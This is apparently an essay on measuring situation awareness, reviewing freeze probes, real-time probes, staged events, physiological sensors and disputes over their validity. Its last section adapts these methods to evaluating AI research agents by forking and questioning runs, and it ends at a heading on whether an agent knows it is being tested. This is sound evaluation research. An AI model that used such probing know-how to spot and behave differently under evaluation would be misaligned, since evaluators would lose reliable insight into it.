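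People also differ in how they trade speed for accuracy. Some researchers time only correct answers, which removes slow mistakes but not lucky guesses. Suppose one controller looks up every answer, takes 4 seconds each time and is always right. Another looks up half of her answers in 4 seconds each and guesses the rest in 1 second each. If each question has two possible answers, half of her guesses will be right. Out of 100 questions, she gets 75 right, and those correct answers take her an average of 3 seconds, so she appears more aware than the first controller.

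Reporting accuracy alongside speed would expose the guessing in this example, because she would get 75% correct and her colleague 100%. Smaller differences in caution are harder to spot, particularly when each person answers only six questions. Questions with more possible answers would help by making lucky guesses less common.

Some of the variation in response times is unrelated to awareness. People read, speak and move their eyes at different speeds, and some questions take longer to understand. Having everyone use both displays removes most of the first problem, and starting the clock when the question ends removes part of the second. But a display with more legible callsigns, which an engineer might reasonably count as an improvement, will shorten response times even if the controllers understand the traffic no better.

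### Pausing and blanking, separately

SAGAT pauses the task and blanks the display, whereas SPAM does neither. If the two methods give different results, an experimenter who compared only those two can't tell which change was responsible. The two choices can be combined in four ways:

| | Display visible | Display blanked |
|---|---|---|
| Task running | SPAM | Neither method |
| Task paused | Freeze with the screen on | SAGAT |

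Gonzalez and Wimisberg's water plant experiment compared the two procedures in the bottom row. A later experiment varied pausing and blanking separately, and each affected both awareness scores and workload.

Making information harder to get from the display worsened answers about particular aircraft more than answers about the scenario in general. The experimenters took this as support for the situated account.

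That fits the water plant results, where covering the screen lowered perception scores most. It also suggests that neither method is simply better. A freeze with the screen off is a harsh test of details that a controller would normally look up. If the traffic keeps moving, she has to find those details while doing her job, which can also make her answers worse.

However, awareness in such an experiment is scored from the answers to the questions. If scores drop when the screen goes blank, the controllers may have become less aware, or they may have been unable to read the answer off the screen. To find out whether blanking harms awareness itself, an experimenter would also need to measure something else, such as how quickly controllers deal with a conflict after the display returns.

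Pausing the task with the screen on protects the operator's performance and means she doesn't have to remember everything. But it gives her unlimited time to study a still picture, so the accuracy of her answers would be a poor measure of what she knew beforehand. Timing her answers would help, and she would have no traffic to distract her. This method would still require a simulator, and she could learn things from the display during the pause that she would otherwise have missed.

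### Which method detects more differences?

In Endsley's 2021 review, SAGAT detected the expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies. The figure rose to 94% in the 64 studies that ran it as she intended, with freezes during the trial, separate scores for each level or query, and enough participants. SPAM detected the expected difference in 64% of studies, and other real-time probes detected it in 73%.

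The fairer comparison between SAGAT and SPAM is 85.5% with 64%. Using 94% overstates SAGAT's advantage, because that figure leaves out poorly run SAGAT studies while the 64% covers SPAM studies of every quality. The figures also imply that SAGAT detected the expected difference in about 80% of the 88 studies where researchers did not use it as intended, which is still higher than SPAM's 64%.

This is decent evidence for SAGAT, but the studies differed in more than their method. If researchers used SPAM to compare more similar displays, it would have found fewer differences even if it were just as good. Scoring each level separately also gives a study more chances to find a difference. If a measure has a 50% chance of detecting a real difference at each of three levels, and the results are independent, a study that counts any one detection as a success has an 88% chance of succeeding. Finally,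 a new display that its designers expected to help may be no better than the old one, in which case a measure that finds no difference is right.

Testing both methods in one experiment avoids differences in display and task, but the results have been mixed. In the Oklahoma study, SPAM better predicted an expert's evaluation of the controllers, while SAGAT better predicted how much work they had left at the end. The novices' SPAM times predicted violations of the separation rules somewhat better than their SAGAT scores did.

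None of these comparisons tested SAGAT fairly. The Oklahoma team stopped the traffic for one question at a time and asked only six in a half-hour session. The novices answered 15 SAGAT questions at the end of the session, without any freezes. Durso, Bleckley and Dattel (2006), in *Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?*, tested whether adding awareness scores to cognitive tests improved predictions of performance on an FAA selection test. They too asked only one SAGAT query per freeze, though researchers now recommend 10 to 15.

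The number of questions matters because right-or-wrong answers are noisy. If a controller would get 70% right in the long run, her score from six questions has a standard error of about 19 percentage points. A response time carries more information than a right-or-wrong answer, so a comparison with few questions probably favours SPAM. A more useful comparison would give each method the same amount of participants' time, including waiting and recovery, and measure how much each one detects. For SAGAT, that would mean few freezes with many queries in each.

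### Staging an event

Neither method can show whether the pilot descending towards the ridge would have thought of the ridge without being asked about it. One solution is for the experimenter to put the ridge in his path, ask nothing, and see whether he climbs.

Amy Pritchett and John Hansman developed this idea for flight simulators. They staged events that called for a visible response from any pilot who was aware of the problem. A pilot on final approach, for example, might overhear a controller clearing another aircraft onto his runway. If he has understood the message, he should break off the landing or at least query the clearance. The experimenter doesn't need to ask him anything, and the event can look like an ordinary part of the flight. The method also captures implicit knowledge, which the pilot can use but can't report.

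The Oklahoma study also included staged errors. Actors playing pilots read back an instruction wrongly, failed to follow it or did not acknowledge it, and a colleague at the controller's side entered a wrong route in the computer. Observers recorded whether and when the instructor corrected each error. The instructors caught about half of the errors (50% when working alone and 54% with the colleague), even though they averaged almost 19 years in the job.

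Such events take a lot of work to design, and each produces very little data. The team staged five errors in each scenario but could score only four. If a person catches half of such errors in the long run, their score on four has a standard error of 25 percentage points. It is therefore unsurprising that instructors who caught more errors in one scenario did not catch more in the other (a correlation of −.18). Adding events would make the scores more precise, but a controller who has caught three mistakes in ten minutes will start looking for more.

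A missed event doesn't show what went wrong. The pilot may not have heard the message, may have heard it without realising that it concerned his runway, or may have understood it and decided he still had time. An event also tests awareness of only one thing, so a pilot who avoids the other aircraft may still not know that he is about to run out of fuel.

Durso and colleagues noticed another limitation. Their staged errors had all already happened when controllers had to catch them, and catching them seemed to depend mainly on attention to the current traffic. They wondered whether anyone could design an error that tests projection. One could set up two aircraft that will conflict in five minutes and record how early the controller acts. But some good controllers wait on purpose, because one of the aircraft may turn anyway.

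### Watching the eyes

Eye tracking continuously records where people look, without interrupting them. If a controller hasn't looked at a corner of the radar for six minutes, she probably doesn't know what the aircraft there are doing now. A designer can use the recording to find parts of a display that people neglect.

Eye tracking can't show whether a controller noticed or understood what she looked at. She can also know about an aircraft without looking at it, for example because its pilot has just reported his altitude over the radio. Moens and colleagues conclude that eye tracking covers only perception, and that workload, emotion and the choice of task all affect it. Lighting and glasses can also interfere with it.

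Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or one of its variants, four found a significant correlation with at least one eye-tracking measure. This count overstates the evidence, because eye trackers produce many measures, and a study that tests five unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold has about a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Moens and colleagues report better results for measures that people control, such as how long they look at something, than for pupil size and blinking.

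### Recording the brain

Festa, Kim, Mica Endsley and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, compared SAGAT scores with electroencephalography (EEG) and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. fNIRS shines light through the skull to track changes in blood oxygen. Participants did a computer task that combines several simple piloting jobs, at three levels of difficulty, and in another condition they only monitored the automation. The team had EEG data from 29 people and fNIRS data from 24, including 18 people who had both.

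An EEG "engagement index", calculated from the strength of brain waves at different frequencies, predicted SAGAT scores even after the team allowed for workload, difficulty and performance. The fNIRS measures did not correlate with SAGAT scores. The EEG result is promising because earlier physiological measures often seemed to track workload instead of awareness. But an engagement index can't show which fact someone has missed, and a pilot could be fully engaged while watching the wrong aircraft.

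People who only monitored the automation scored about half as well on SAGAT as those who did the task themselves, and EEG measures distinguished the two conditions with 76% accuracy. If the analysis weighted the two conditions equally, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so 76% would be fairly good. If each of the three active conditions counted as much as the monitoring condition, always guessing "active" would be right 75% of the time, so 76% would be barely better. Either way, it is much easier to tell whether someone is doing a task or watching it than whether they understand it.

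Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used more sensors and a stricter test. (This is Tristan Endsley, not the inventor of SAGAT.) They fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor for the heart, breathing, skin, eyes and brain, and had them do an expanded version of the same piloting task for 24 minutes. The task froze twelve times at unpredictable moments. Each time, the screen went blank and participants answered 18 yes/no questions, six for each level of awareness, drawn from a bank of 91.

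The team then checked how well the sensor readings predicted scores that they had not used to build the model. They measured this with Q², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average:

| Score | Q² |
|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 |
| Projection | 0.26 |
| Total | 0.36 |

A Q² of 0.36 means the typical error was about 20% smaller than if the average had been guessed every time. For comprehension, predictions from the sensors were no better than guessing the average. Smith and colleagues point out that all their models beat ones built on shuffled scores, but those can do worse than guessing the average, so beating them doesn't make a prediction useful.

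Noise in the scores probably explains part of this. A score based on six yes/no questions has a standard error of about 18 percentage points for someone who would get 75% right in the long run, and sensors can't predict that random variation. The total is less noisy because it is based on 18 questions, which may be one reason the sensors predicted it best. But the sensors may have succeeded partly by detecting workload. The busy trials had 18 main events and the easy ones had 9, so a sensor that picked up the strain of a busy trial could predict a lower score without detecting awareness.

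Both teams used freeze probes to measure people's awareness, so their sensors can't yet replace the probes. A model trained to predict answers given with the screen off may partly be learning who remembers the screen well. Testing it against staged events would help separate awareness from memory, although with four events per person this would require a great many people.

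## Do probe scores predict performance?

Engineers who test a display with freeze probes usually want it to help operators do their jobs better, so a higher SA score is useful to them mainly as a sign that the display will help. Endsley's 2021 review seemed to show that SA scores predict performance. According to Endsley and Sasangohar's (2025) summary in *Human factors and ergonomics*, 89% of studies that used objective measures of SA found that these measures predicted performance, with a mean correlation of .46. The mean was .459 for SAGAT and .411 for SPAM. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and psychologists usually call .3 medium and .5 large.

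Both the 89% and the .46 depend heavily on how Endsley counted.

### One significant result was enough

Endsley gave a paper 1 point for an SA measure if at least one of the measure's correlations with performance was positive and statistically significant. If the best result only came close to significance, the paper got half a point, and if none came close, it got nothing. A paper that reported ten correlations therefore got the full point whether all ten were significant or only one was. She calculated the mean correlations using only results that were significant or nearly so.

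Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, reanalyzed the papers Endsley had used and added the results missing from her analysis. They could use 38 of the 46 papers, which reported 241 correlations between SA and performance. Of these, 124 were not statistically significant. The mean of all 241 was .29, and they calculated that Endsley's method had overstated it by 56%.

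The 89% is also less impressive than it looks, because a medium correlation tested several times per paper would produce a figure close to that. The typical paper tested 24 people and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is a medium .29, a study of 24 people has about a 41% chance of finding it significant. The chance that at least one of three tests is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 80%, and with six tests it is about 96%. These calculations treat the tests as independent, which overstates the chances, since the same people supply the data for every test.

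If the correlation were zero, only 14% of papers with three tests would get at least one significant positive result by chance, and 26% of papers with six. Unless researchers left a great many failures unreported, the 89% is good evidence that SA scores are related to performance, but poor evidence that the relationship is strong.

A worse problem is that the mean correlations include only results that were significant or close to it. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about .34 to be significant on Endsley's one-tailed test, and about .27 to come close. If SA were unrelated to performance, about one correlation in ten would still be included by chance, and those would average about .36. If the true correlation were .29 in every case, those included would average about .42, not far from what she reported.

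The threshold also falls as studies get larger, from about .55 with 10 people to .17 with 100, so a measure that researchers tend to use in small studies will get a higher average. This could explain the small gap between SAGAT and SPAM. It could also explain the highest average in the review, .533, for queries asked only at the end of a trial, a procedure that Endsley advises against.

Even an average correlation of .29 may be too high. Bakdash and colleagues found another 139 results, in 14 of the papers, that researchers had clearly tested but either left out or described only as "not significant". If those results averaged .10, including them would lower a simple average from .29 to about .22. Ten of the papers also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One study of 10 participants reported a correlation of .32 as significant, but a correlation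 of that size is far from significant with 10 people.

Bakdash and colleagues add that Endsley's sensitivity figures come from the same "at least one" rule. They did not recalculate those figures, so their paper does not provide corrected ones.

### Does all awareness have to matter for all performance?

Endsley's reason for her method was that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures," which is surely true. A controller who knows which aircraft are about to enter her sector will probably accept them sooner, but she may be no better at keeping apart the aircraft already in it. Averaging in the correlation between this knowledge and keeping aircraft apart would make the knowledge look less useful than it is.

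*Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* (Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, 2009) reports that total SAGAT scores did not correlate significantly with performance in the FAA experiment with ten controllers, but scores on some individual queries did. Those queries may have covered the facts that mattered, or the correlations may have been false positives, which become more likely as an experimenter tests more queries.

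To test the idea properly, Endsley would have to say beforehand which query should predict which outcome, then report the correlation for every pair on her list. If those pairs correlated at .45 and the others at .10, she would be right, and researchers would know what to measure next time.

Endsley and Sasangohar replied briefly to the criticism in 2025, in a response to an article by Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma that described ergonomics as a fading discipline. They said that Bakdash and his colleagues had failed to consider how different aspects of SA logically link to different aspects of performance. This restated the rationale but did not answer the statistical objection. They did not explain how to identify those links without looking at the results, and they repeated the .46 figure without mentioning that it leaves out the non-significant correlations.

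The data give the rationale some support. Correlations varied much more than chance would explain, even within a single paper. But the standard deviation of the true correlations was about .21 between papers and only .11 within them, so about four-fifths of the variance lay between papers. If correlations varied mainly because one kind of awareness helps with one part of a job and not another, we might expect more of the variation within papers, where the same people did the same job. Endsley could answer that some papers measured the wrong things throughout. It seems at least as likely that SA matters more in some tasks than in others.

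### Larger collections of studies

The 2020 critique covered only papers that Endsley had chosen. For *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (2022), the same group, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, searched the literature themselves. They combined 678 correlations between performance and ten measures of SA, taken from 77 papers. The mean correlation was .26. Individual correlations could plausibly lie anywhere from −.15 to .60, and the team could not explain most of the variation.

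A range that wide matters more to an engineer than the average does, because SA scores in her own simulator might be a good guide to performance or useless, and she can't tell which from the average of 77 papers. In sport, for example, SAGAT scores seem to be a poor guide. Moens and colleagues cite a review that found they did not significantly predict athletes' performance, perhaps because strength and speed matter so much.

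Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026) describe the association between SA and task performance as moderate in their meta-analysis of 87 studies published from 2000 to 2024. A moderate association is consistent with .26 or .29. Only some of their 265 effect sizes concern performance, because the meta-analysis also covers seven factors that might influence SA.

Three analyses with different selections of papers therefore point to a positive, medium-sized relationship. Bakdash and colleagues call it weak and suggest that the major theories of SA may need revising, but whether .26 is weak depends on its intended use.

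### Judging one person

Suppose an instructor has SA scores for two trainee controllers and wants to know which will do better. If scores and performance follow normal curves, she can expect to be right this often by picking the higher scorer:

| Correlation between SA score and performance | Higher scorer also performs better | Reduction in typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None |
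| .26 | 58% | 3% |
| .46 | 65% | 11% |
| .60 | 70% | 20% |

The last column compares her predictions with simply predicting average performance for everyone. At .26, her predictions are barely better. She should not fail a trainee based on one score, and she would have to be careful even at the top of the plausible range.

It is even harder to use these correlations to judge how one trainee is doing today. Nearly all of them compare different people, and a relationship between people need not hold within one person. Experienced controllers may score higher and perform better than beginners, even if no individual controller performs better on days when her score is high.

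In *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management*, Loft and colleagues (2018) measured people repeatedly while they tracked vessels around a simulated submarine. According to Endsley's review, people with higher SA scores performed better than people with lower scores, but changes in a person's own score did not predict how well that person then did.

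This is a more serious result for the theory than a low average correlation. If awareness drives performance, a person should do worse after losing track of the vessels. Comparing people with themselves also rules out lasting differences between them, such as ability or motivation, as explanations. The queries in this study identified vessels by contact number, so a good memory for numbers could have raised some people's scores every time. If those people were also better at the task for other reasons, the scores would predict who performed better overall, but not when each person did better or worse.

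But noise could also have hidden a real effect. Suppose a person's true awareness averages 70% and varies by about 5 percentage points between freezes, and each freeze contains ten queries. The standard error of her score on each freeze is about 14 points, so nearly all of the variation in her scores is chance. Even if her true awareness correlated with her performance at .5 across freezes, and the experimenter measured performance perfectly, the observed correlation would be only about .16, which would take many freezes to detect.

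Engineers are in a better position than instructors because they compare averages across many answers rather than judging individuals. They still can't assume that a gain in SA will improve performance. If a new display raised SA scores by half a standard deviation, and the whole correlation of .26 were causal, performance would improve by 0.13 standard deviations. An engineer would need about 930 people on each display, with nobody using both, to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. She could easily find a clear improvement in SA and no visible change in performance. She would not know whether the performance benefit was small or absent, so she should not report the SA gain as a performance gain.

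### Three measures in one exercise

Freeze probes did much better in a 2009 experiment by Salmon and his colleagues. Twenty students at Brunel University each played a military commander planning an operation on the campus. They received reports from computer-simulated soldiers and had to mark a map with buildings of three or more storeys, routes, sensitive and hostile areas, and events such as a fire or a sniper. Salmon's team scored each map against an expert's version with 25 markers, and the average score was 85%.

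The researchers measured situation awareness in three ways. Participants answered 24 SAGAT-style queries during random freezes. Afterwards they rated their own awareness on the SART scale and answered interview questions about their decisions. The researchers turned the interview answers into a network of linked ideas and compared it with an expert's network.

Only the freeze probe predicted the quality of the maps. The correlation was .66 for total scores and .69 for comprehension queries alone. Scores on SART and the interview did not correlate significantly with performance.

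The team tested eleven possible predictors of performance, and the .66 correlation remains statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. With 20 people, though, the estimate is imprecise, and the true correlation could be anywhere from about .3 to .85.

The task probably also raised the correlation, because the perception queries were about the location and number of things like fires, buildings and enemy forces, and the performance score depended on marking many of the same things on a map. Someone who has just marked a fire correctly can usually say where it is. The correlation should therefore be higher than in air combat, where a pilot can know where every enemy is and still lose. But if this overlap were the whole explanation, the perception queries should have predicted performance best, and their correlation was not significant. The projection queries could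 hardly have predicted performance, because no participant got more than one right.

Scores from the three methods did not correlate significantly with one another. Salmon and colleagues took this to mean that the methods measured different things. This fits their analysis of the questions, in which the freeze queries concern particular objects, SART concerns general features such as how complex and changeable the situation is, and the interview concerns goals and decisions. But a study of 20 people would miss a true correlation of .4 more often than not, so some agreement may have gone undetected.

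They also concluded from the comparison that a freeze probe suits a task in which the experimenter can work out beforehand what a person ought to know. If the task is changeable and nobody knows how it will turn out, she can't write good queries in advance, so they suggest a more flexible method, such as an interview.

### Does awareness explain performance or rename it?

Salmon and his colleagues concluded that the freeze probe was the most accurate of the three SA measures because only its scores correlated with performance. They assumed that people with better SA would produce better maps. That is reasonable, but if researchers always assume it, they can never find that SA doesn't predict performance, because they can dismiss any measure that doesn't correlate with performance as not measuring SA.

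In their 2004 article *Human Factors and Folk Models*, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the broader complaint that terms like "situation awareness" rename the thing they are supposed to explain, and that nobody could prove claims about them false. Suppose a crew flies into a mountain and an investigator reports that they lost situation awareness. If his only evidence for the loss is the crash, his report describes the accident in other words without explaining it. Moens and colleagues mention a related concern, that investigators can use "losing SA" to blame the people involved.

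Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that SA is distinct from attention, memory, workload, decisions and performance. Endsley and Sasangohar say this reply "thoroughly debunked" the critique.

The reply is convincing about freeze probes. Before the fight is over, an experimenter records what the pilot knows and checks it against the simulator. A pilot can answer every query correctly and be shot down a minute later. The correlation between pilots' answers and their results could therefore have been zero, so a claim that it is high can be false. Bakdash and colleagues point out that some researchers have instead used task performance as their measure of SA, and Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint is fair for those studies.

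Counting only significant results makes the reasoning circular again, because the outcome then decides which awareness was relevant. This part of Bakdash and colleagues' argument goes beyond statistics, because researchers have not tested a theory if they can confirm it only by selecting the results that support it.

Endsley's theory says that good SA makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. A modest correlation fits the theory, but it supports the theory only if the theory rules out some other results. Plausible correlations range from −.15 to .60, so the theory's defenders need to predict which tasks will be near the top of that range.

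It is also unclear what the general term "SA" adds to an explanation. Suppose a controller lets two aircraft get too close, and a freeze a minute earlier showed that she had the altitude of one of them wrong. The wrong altitude explains the mistake quite well. Saying that she had poor SA adds something only if it implies more, for example that she was probably wrong about other aircraft too. Moens and colleagues quote a critic who called SA "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". If the critic is right, a total SA score would predict little once researchers had allowed for attention, memory and experience. Researchers can check this by measuring those as well and testing whether the SA score improves the prediction.

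A researcher comparing displays can report that controllers with the new display knew more altitudes and fewer destinations. That finding is useful even if the dispute over whether SA is a single thing remains unsettled. She needs SA to be a valid general concept only if she wants to combine the query scores and call the result a person's level of awareness.

### How consistent are the scores?

Whether queries belong in one total depends partly on reliability, and there is surprisingly little evidence about that for a method in use since the 1980s. Endsley reported very high correlations between repeated tests of four people. Moens and colleagues describe a review that looked for reliability evidence in five SAGAT studies and found it in only two, where it was favourable but of low quality. They found none for real-time probes such as SPAM or for the variants of SAGAT.

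In the study of nursing students, internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) ranged from .373 to .723, while researchers usually want at least .70. The Brunel students averaged about 11 out of 24, with a standard deviation of 3.8. If their scores were as consistent as the best figure from the nursing study, a student's score would typically be off by about 2 points in either direction. At the worst figure, it would typically be off by about 3 points, and a student who scored 14 could have a long-run average as low as 8 or as high as 20.

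Low consistency can reflect uneven knowledge rather than faulty queries. A controller who watches altitudes closely may neglect the weather, so her scores on the two queries will not correlate, and alpha will be low even if both queries are excellent. In that case the experimenter should score the queries separately, as Endsley recommends anyway.

Unreliable scores also lower the observed correlation with performance. If the reliability of the SA scores is .5 and that of the performance measure is .8, an observed correlation of .26 implies a true one of about .41. So awareness itself may be more strongly related to performance than the meta-analyses suggest. This doesn't help the instructor with her two trainees, though, because she has only the unreliable scores.

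Moens and colleagues still call SAGAT the current gold standard. They say it predicts performance better than real-time probes do, but that claim, like their other evidence for its validity, rests on Endsley's own reviews. They also cite the 2020 critique as a warning that her method can overestimate. The .26 from Bakdash and colleagues is useful because they are outside critics who had no reason to favor SAGAT. They also found that SA measures predict performance, though less well than Endsley's reviews suggest.

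Two other things may make SAGAT look better than it is. Researchers often validate new tools by comparing them with SAGAT, so a tool that measures some other useful part of awareness can look like a failure. Moens and colleagues also suspect that the queries in published studies are better than the ones people write for everyday use. A good record in flight simulators is therefore only limited evidence that new queries written for a different job will predict performance there, and whoever writes them has to check.

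## Which of these problems arise when the subject is an AI research agent?

Suppose an AI research agent has ten hours to make a small language model better at school mathematics. Six hours in, it has completed twelve training runs, and the scores have barely moved since the eighth. It could keep tuning its method, or it could test another explanation for the stalled scores, such as a scoring script that rejects correct answers because of their format. It could also stop and hand in the best model it has. An evaluator wants to know which it would choose.

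If the researcher were human, she would have to interrupt him, and he would return to work having heard her question. With an agent, she can copy the run as it stands at hour six, ask the question in the copy (called a fork), write down the answer and delete the fork. This is called a discarded probe, and the original run continues without the question in its context. She could instead use a retained probe, which means asking the original run and leaving the question and answer in its context.

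Questioning a fork of the agent and then discarding it can't harm the original run, as long as nothing leaks out of the fork. No human study can do this. Even the baseline trials in Endsley's air combat experiment used pilots who had answered questions in earlier trials.

Researchers already use discarded probes on simulated people. In *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026), language models played people who answered five questions about their municipality before and after receiving a message. The experimenters recorded each answer but left it out of the story the model continued from, so that earlier ratings could not anchor later ones.

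The answer still comes from a copy that has received the question, so deleting the fork does not protect the answer. Sarter and Woods's objection therefore applies to agents too. No published study seems to have directly tested whether a neutral question changes what a research agent decides. The evidence so far is the human findings, studies of simpler agents, and one experiment that forked three research runs and told the agent to reconsider.

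### What does the fork have to copy?

If the agent must answer immediately and without tools, the fork needs only the agent's context, the same model and the same settings. Even keeping the same model can be difficult. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested systems that choose an agent's next action. When they repeated 2,783 decisions on one commercial system five days later, only 96.3% of the choices matched. An evaluator who forks the agent a week later may therefore be questioning a slightly different agent.

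If the agent may check things before it answers, the fork must also include the agent's surroundings, which *Planarian* (2026) defines as the files and running processes on the agent's machine and the state of any outside services it uses.

| Part of the run | What can go wrong if the fork lacks its own faithful copy |
|---|---|
| Context: instructions, messages, tool results, summaries | The agent answers from a different history |
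| Files: code, data, logs, saved models | It can't check run 12, or it finds a later version |
| Running jobs and open sessions | A training run in progress looks as if it has crashed |
| Databases and online services | The fork and the original change the same records |

Copying only some of these can be worse than copying none. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes a program connected to a database. If a fork copies only the database, the program is left working from out-of-date information about it. If only the program is copied, the fork's changes affect the database the original is using, which disturbs the original.

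Copying everything on one machine has become fairly fast. The tool in *Agentic Data Environments* saved a gigabyte of memory and files in about 1.5 seconds, compared with almost nine seconds for an older method. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) copies tools while they are running, because saving the files and restarting the tools takes time and memory. But *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that a copied sandbox can restore only what is inside it. If the forked agent writes to a remote database, deleting the fork won't undo the change, so the evaluator should probably cut the fork off from anything outside the sandbox that it could alter.

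Running jobs can also affect the agent's choice. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, forked runs much like the one in the example. In one fork, the agent switched to a lighter training method because an earlier job had not finished and it judged that the GPUs had no room for another full one. An evaluator who saw only the switch might have thought the agent had changed its mind about the science. If she had forgotten to copy the unfinished job into the fork, the agent might never have switched.

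### Does the agent remember or look things up?

The agent can still read its transcript while it answers, so questioning it is more like SPAM, which leaves the displays visible, than like SAGAT. If the evaluator asks what run 12 scored, the agent can look up the figure in its context. A correct answer shows that the agent can find the score when asked, but gives little evidence about whether the score influenced its plans.

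SPAM deals with this by timing the answers. The nearest equivalent for an agent might be how much reasoning or how many tool calls it needs before it answers. This is an inference from the human method, and the measure may be unreliable because an agent might well write a long answer to an easy question as a matter of style.

Blanking doesn't transfer well either. A controller whose screen goes dark still has her memory, but a language model without its transcript has only its general training and whatever it can find in files. When Li and colleagues removed the history from their agents' situations, accuracy fell sharply wherever earlier observations mattered. An evaluator who did the same at hour six would mostly learn that the agent needs its transcript. She could instead turn off the agent's tools and keep its context, to see what it can answer without reopening its log files.

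Forgetting becomes a problem again when the agent's history outgrows its context window. The software that runs the agent then often replaces older messages with a summary. Suppose run 5 failed because the disk was full, but the summary records only that it failed. The agent may then treat a good method as a bad one. A human's memory of a detail fades over seconds, whereas the agent would lose this detail all at once, when the summary replaced the messages. If so, forks made just before and just after the summary should give different answers about why run 5 failed, while forks made an hour apart with no summary between them should mostly agree.

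Agents also neglect information that they still have. Lim and colleagues gave their agents a journal of past experiments, and in some runs the agents repeated attempts that the journal listed as failures. The researchers suggest that recent observations and logs crowd out older questions about whether the strategy is working. An evaluator who asks a fact question could easily miss this lapse. If she asks whether the agent has tried a higher learning rate, the agent can search the journal and correctly say yes, even though it was about to repeat the attempt when she asked.

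Li and colleagues found a clear case of a system failing to use facts it could read. They wrote situations in which an ordered list of rules and a few facts determined the right action. One fast system, JEV, got nearly all the facts right when asked about them separately, and always chose the right action when given only a list of facts. When given the full history instead, it chose correctly 79% of the time. JEV picks from a list of options without writing out its reasoning, so a research agent may not have the same weakness. GPT-6.1, a reasoning model tested for comparison, chose correctly 93% of the time when given the full history, and most of its errors came from getting a fact wrong.

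### Can the question start the deliberation?

At hour six, the original agent may be about to launch run 13 with a slightly lower learning rate, having never considered that the scoring script might be faulty. The evaluator's question to the forked agent includes "test a rival explanation" as one of three options. The forked agent then notices some oddly formatted answers in the log and says that it would check the script. This impresses the evaluator, but the original agent still launches run 13. As in the case of the pilot and the ridge, the question prompted the fork to consider something the original had not.

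Lim and colleagues seem to have come closest to testing this. They took three finished runs in which one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, had used supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) throughout. The tasks were school mathematics, programming and competition mathematics. They forked each run partway through. In one fork, they told the agent to reconsider its strategy, without naming an alternative. In another, they told it to switch to a named alternative built around reinforcement learning, which rewards the model being trained for correct answers.

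All three agents that were only told to reconsider kept their strategy. This is some evidence that a general question will not transform an agent's plans, but with only three forks, there would be a one in eight chance of seeing no change even if the instruction changed the strategy half the time. Lim and colleagues also chose the branch points afterwards, in runs where they knew the agent had persisted.

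The instruction may have affected the agents even though they kept their strategy. They went on to use different data, filters and settings. On the programming task, the fork scored 31.7%, while the original scored 52.0%. With one run each, the gap could be chance, but an evaluator who recorded only the strategy would have missed it.

The agents told to switch did so competently. On school mathematics, the score rose to 65.2%, compared with 47.8% for the original. They were following an order, so this doesn't show that merely mentioning reinforcement learning would have persuaded them, and some evidence suggests it wouldn't have. In three other runs, a second agent reviewed the work. The main agent adopted all 22 of its suggestions for improving the existing method and none of the 21 for changing methods. On the programming task, the main agent wrote scripts for reinforcement learning but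 never ran them.

*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) used a stronger nudge, instructing two of the forked research agents in each round to pick a different approach from the current one. The paper treats these two as interchangeable with the rest, which suggests that the instruction made little difference to the results. But the two groups could have reached similar results in different ways, which would matter to an evaluator interested in an agent's judgment.

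At the start of each later session, every agent in *Fork-and-Flush* also got a message telling it to keep working and not to stop. If the agent in the example had received that message, "stop" would not be a real option, and its answer would mainly show that it can follow instructions.

The experiment by Li and colleagues was much larger, which makes small effects easier to detect. They asked systems to choose an action in 2,783 situations from household games, customer service, web tasks and similar settings, with or without a list of factual questions before the choice. For most of the fast systems, merely listing the questions raised accuracy by between 0.6 and 3 percentage points. For GPT-6.1 the estimate was 0.8, which could be chance. The effect might be larger for research decisions, which leave more room for a question to suggest something new.

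They also added each system's own answers to the list, much as a retained probe would. The average effect was again small, but choices changed in both directions. For four strong systems, adding the answers corrected 25% to 34% of the wrong choices the systems had made with all their facts right, and made 2% to 4% of their correct choices wrong. An evaluator who leaves her questions in a run can't assume that a small average change means each decision stayed the same.

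Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained detectors to read four states, including happiness and focus, from the internal activity of eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Over 100 conversations with each model, they asked it to rate these states from 0 to 9, and removed each question and answer before the conversation continued. They compared the detectors' readings just after the rating question with their readings at the same point after the user's next ordinary message.

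The rating question moved the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, as did a neutral question about the length of the last reply. The ratings were related to the readings taken after the question, but only weakly to those taken before it. Removing the question kept it from affecting the rest of the conversation, but the ratings still mostly reflected a state that the question had helped produce.

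The experiment used small models reporting on moods, and a large change in internal activity doesn't necessarily alter a decision. An agent with overwhelming reasons to test the scoring script will probably choose to test it however the question changes its activations. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that a discarded probe shows what state the agent was in before the question.

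Studies of interrupted models are of limited help here, because the interruptions usually change the task. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), users added to, revised or withdrew their requests while an agent was navigating websites, and the agents often continued with outdated assumptions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) interrupted models mid-reasoning with new information, and noted that nothing was known about the effects of doing so. The evaluator can at least avoid interrupting the agent mid-reasoning by forking it between steps, after it has finished one action and before it starts the next.

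### Does the agent know that it is a test?

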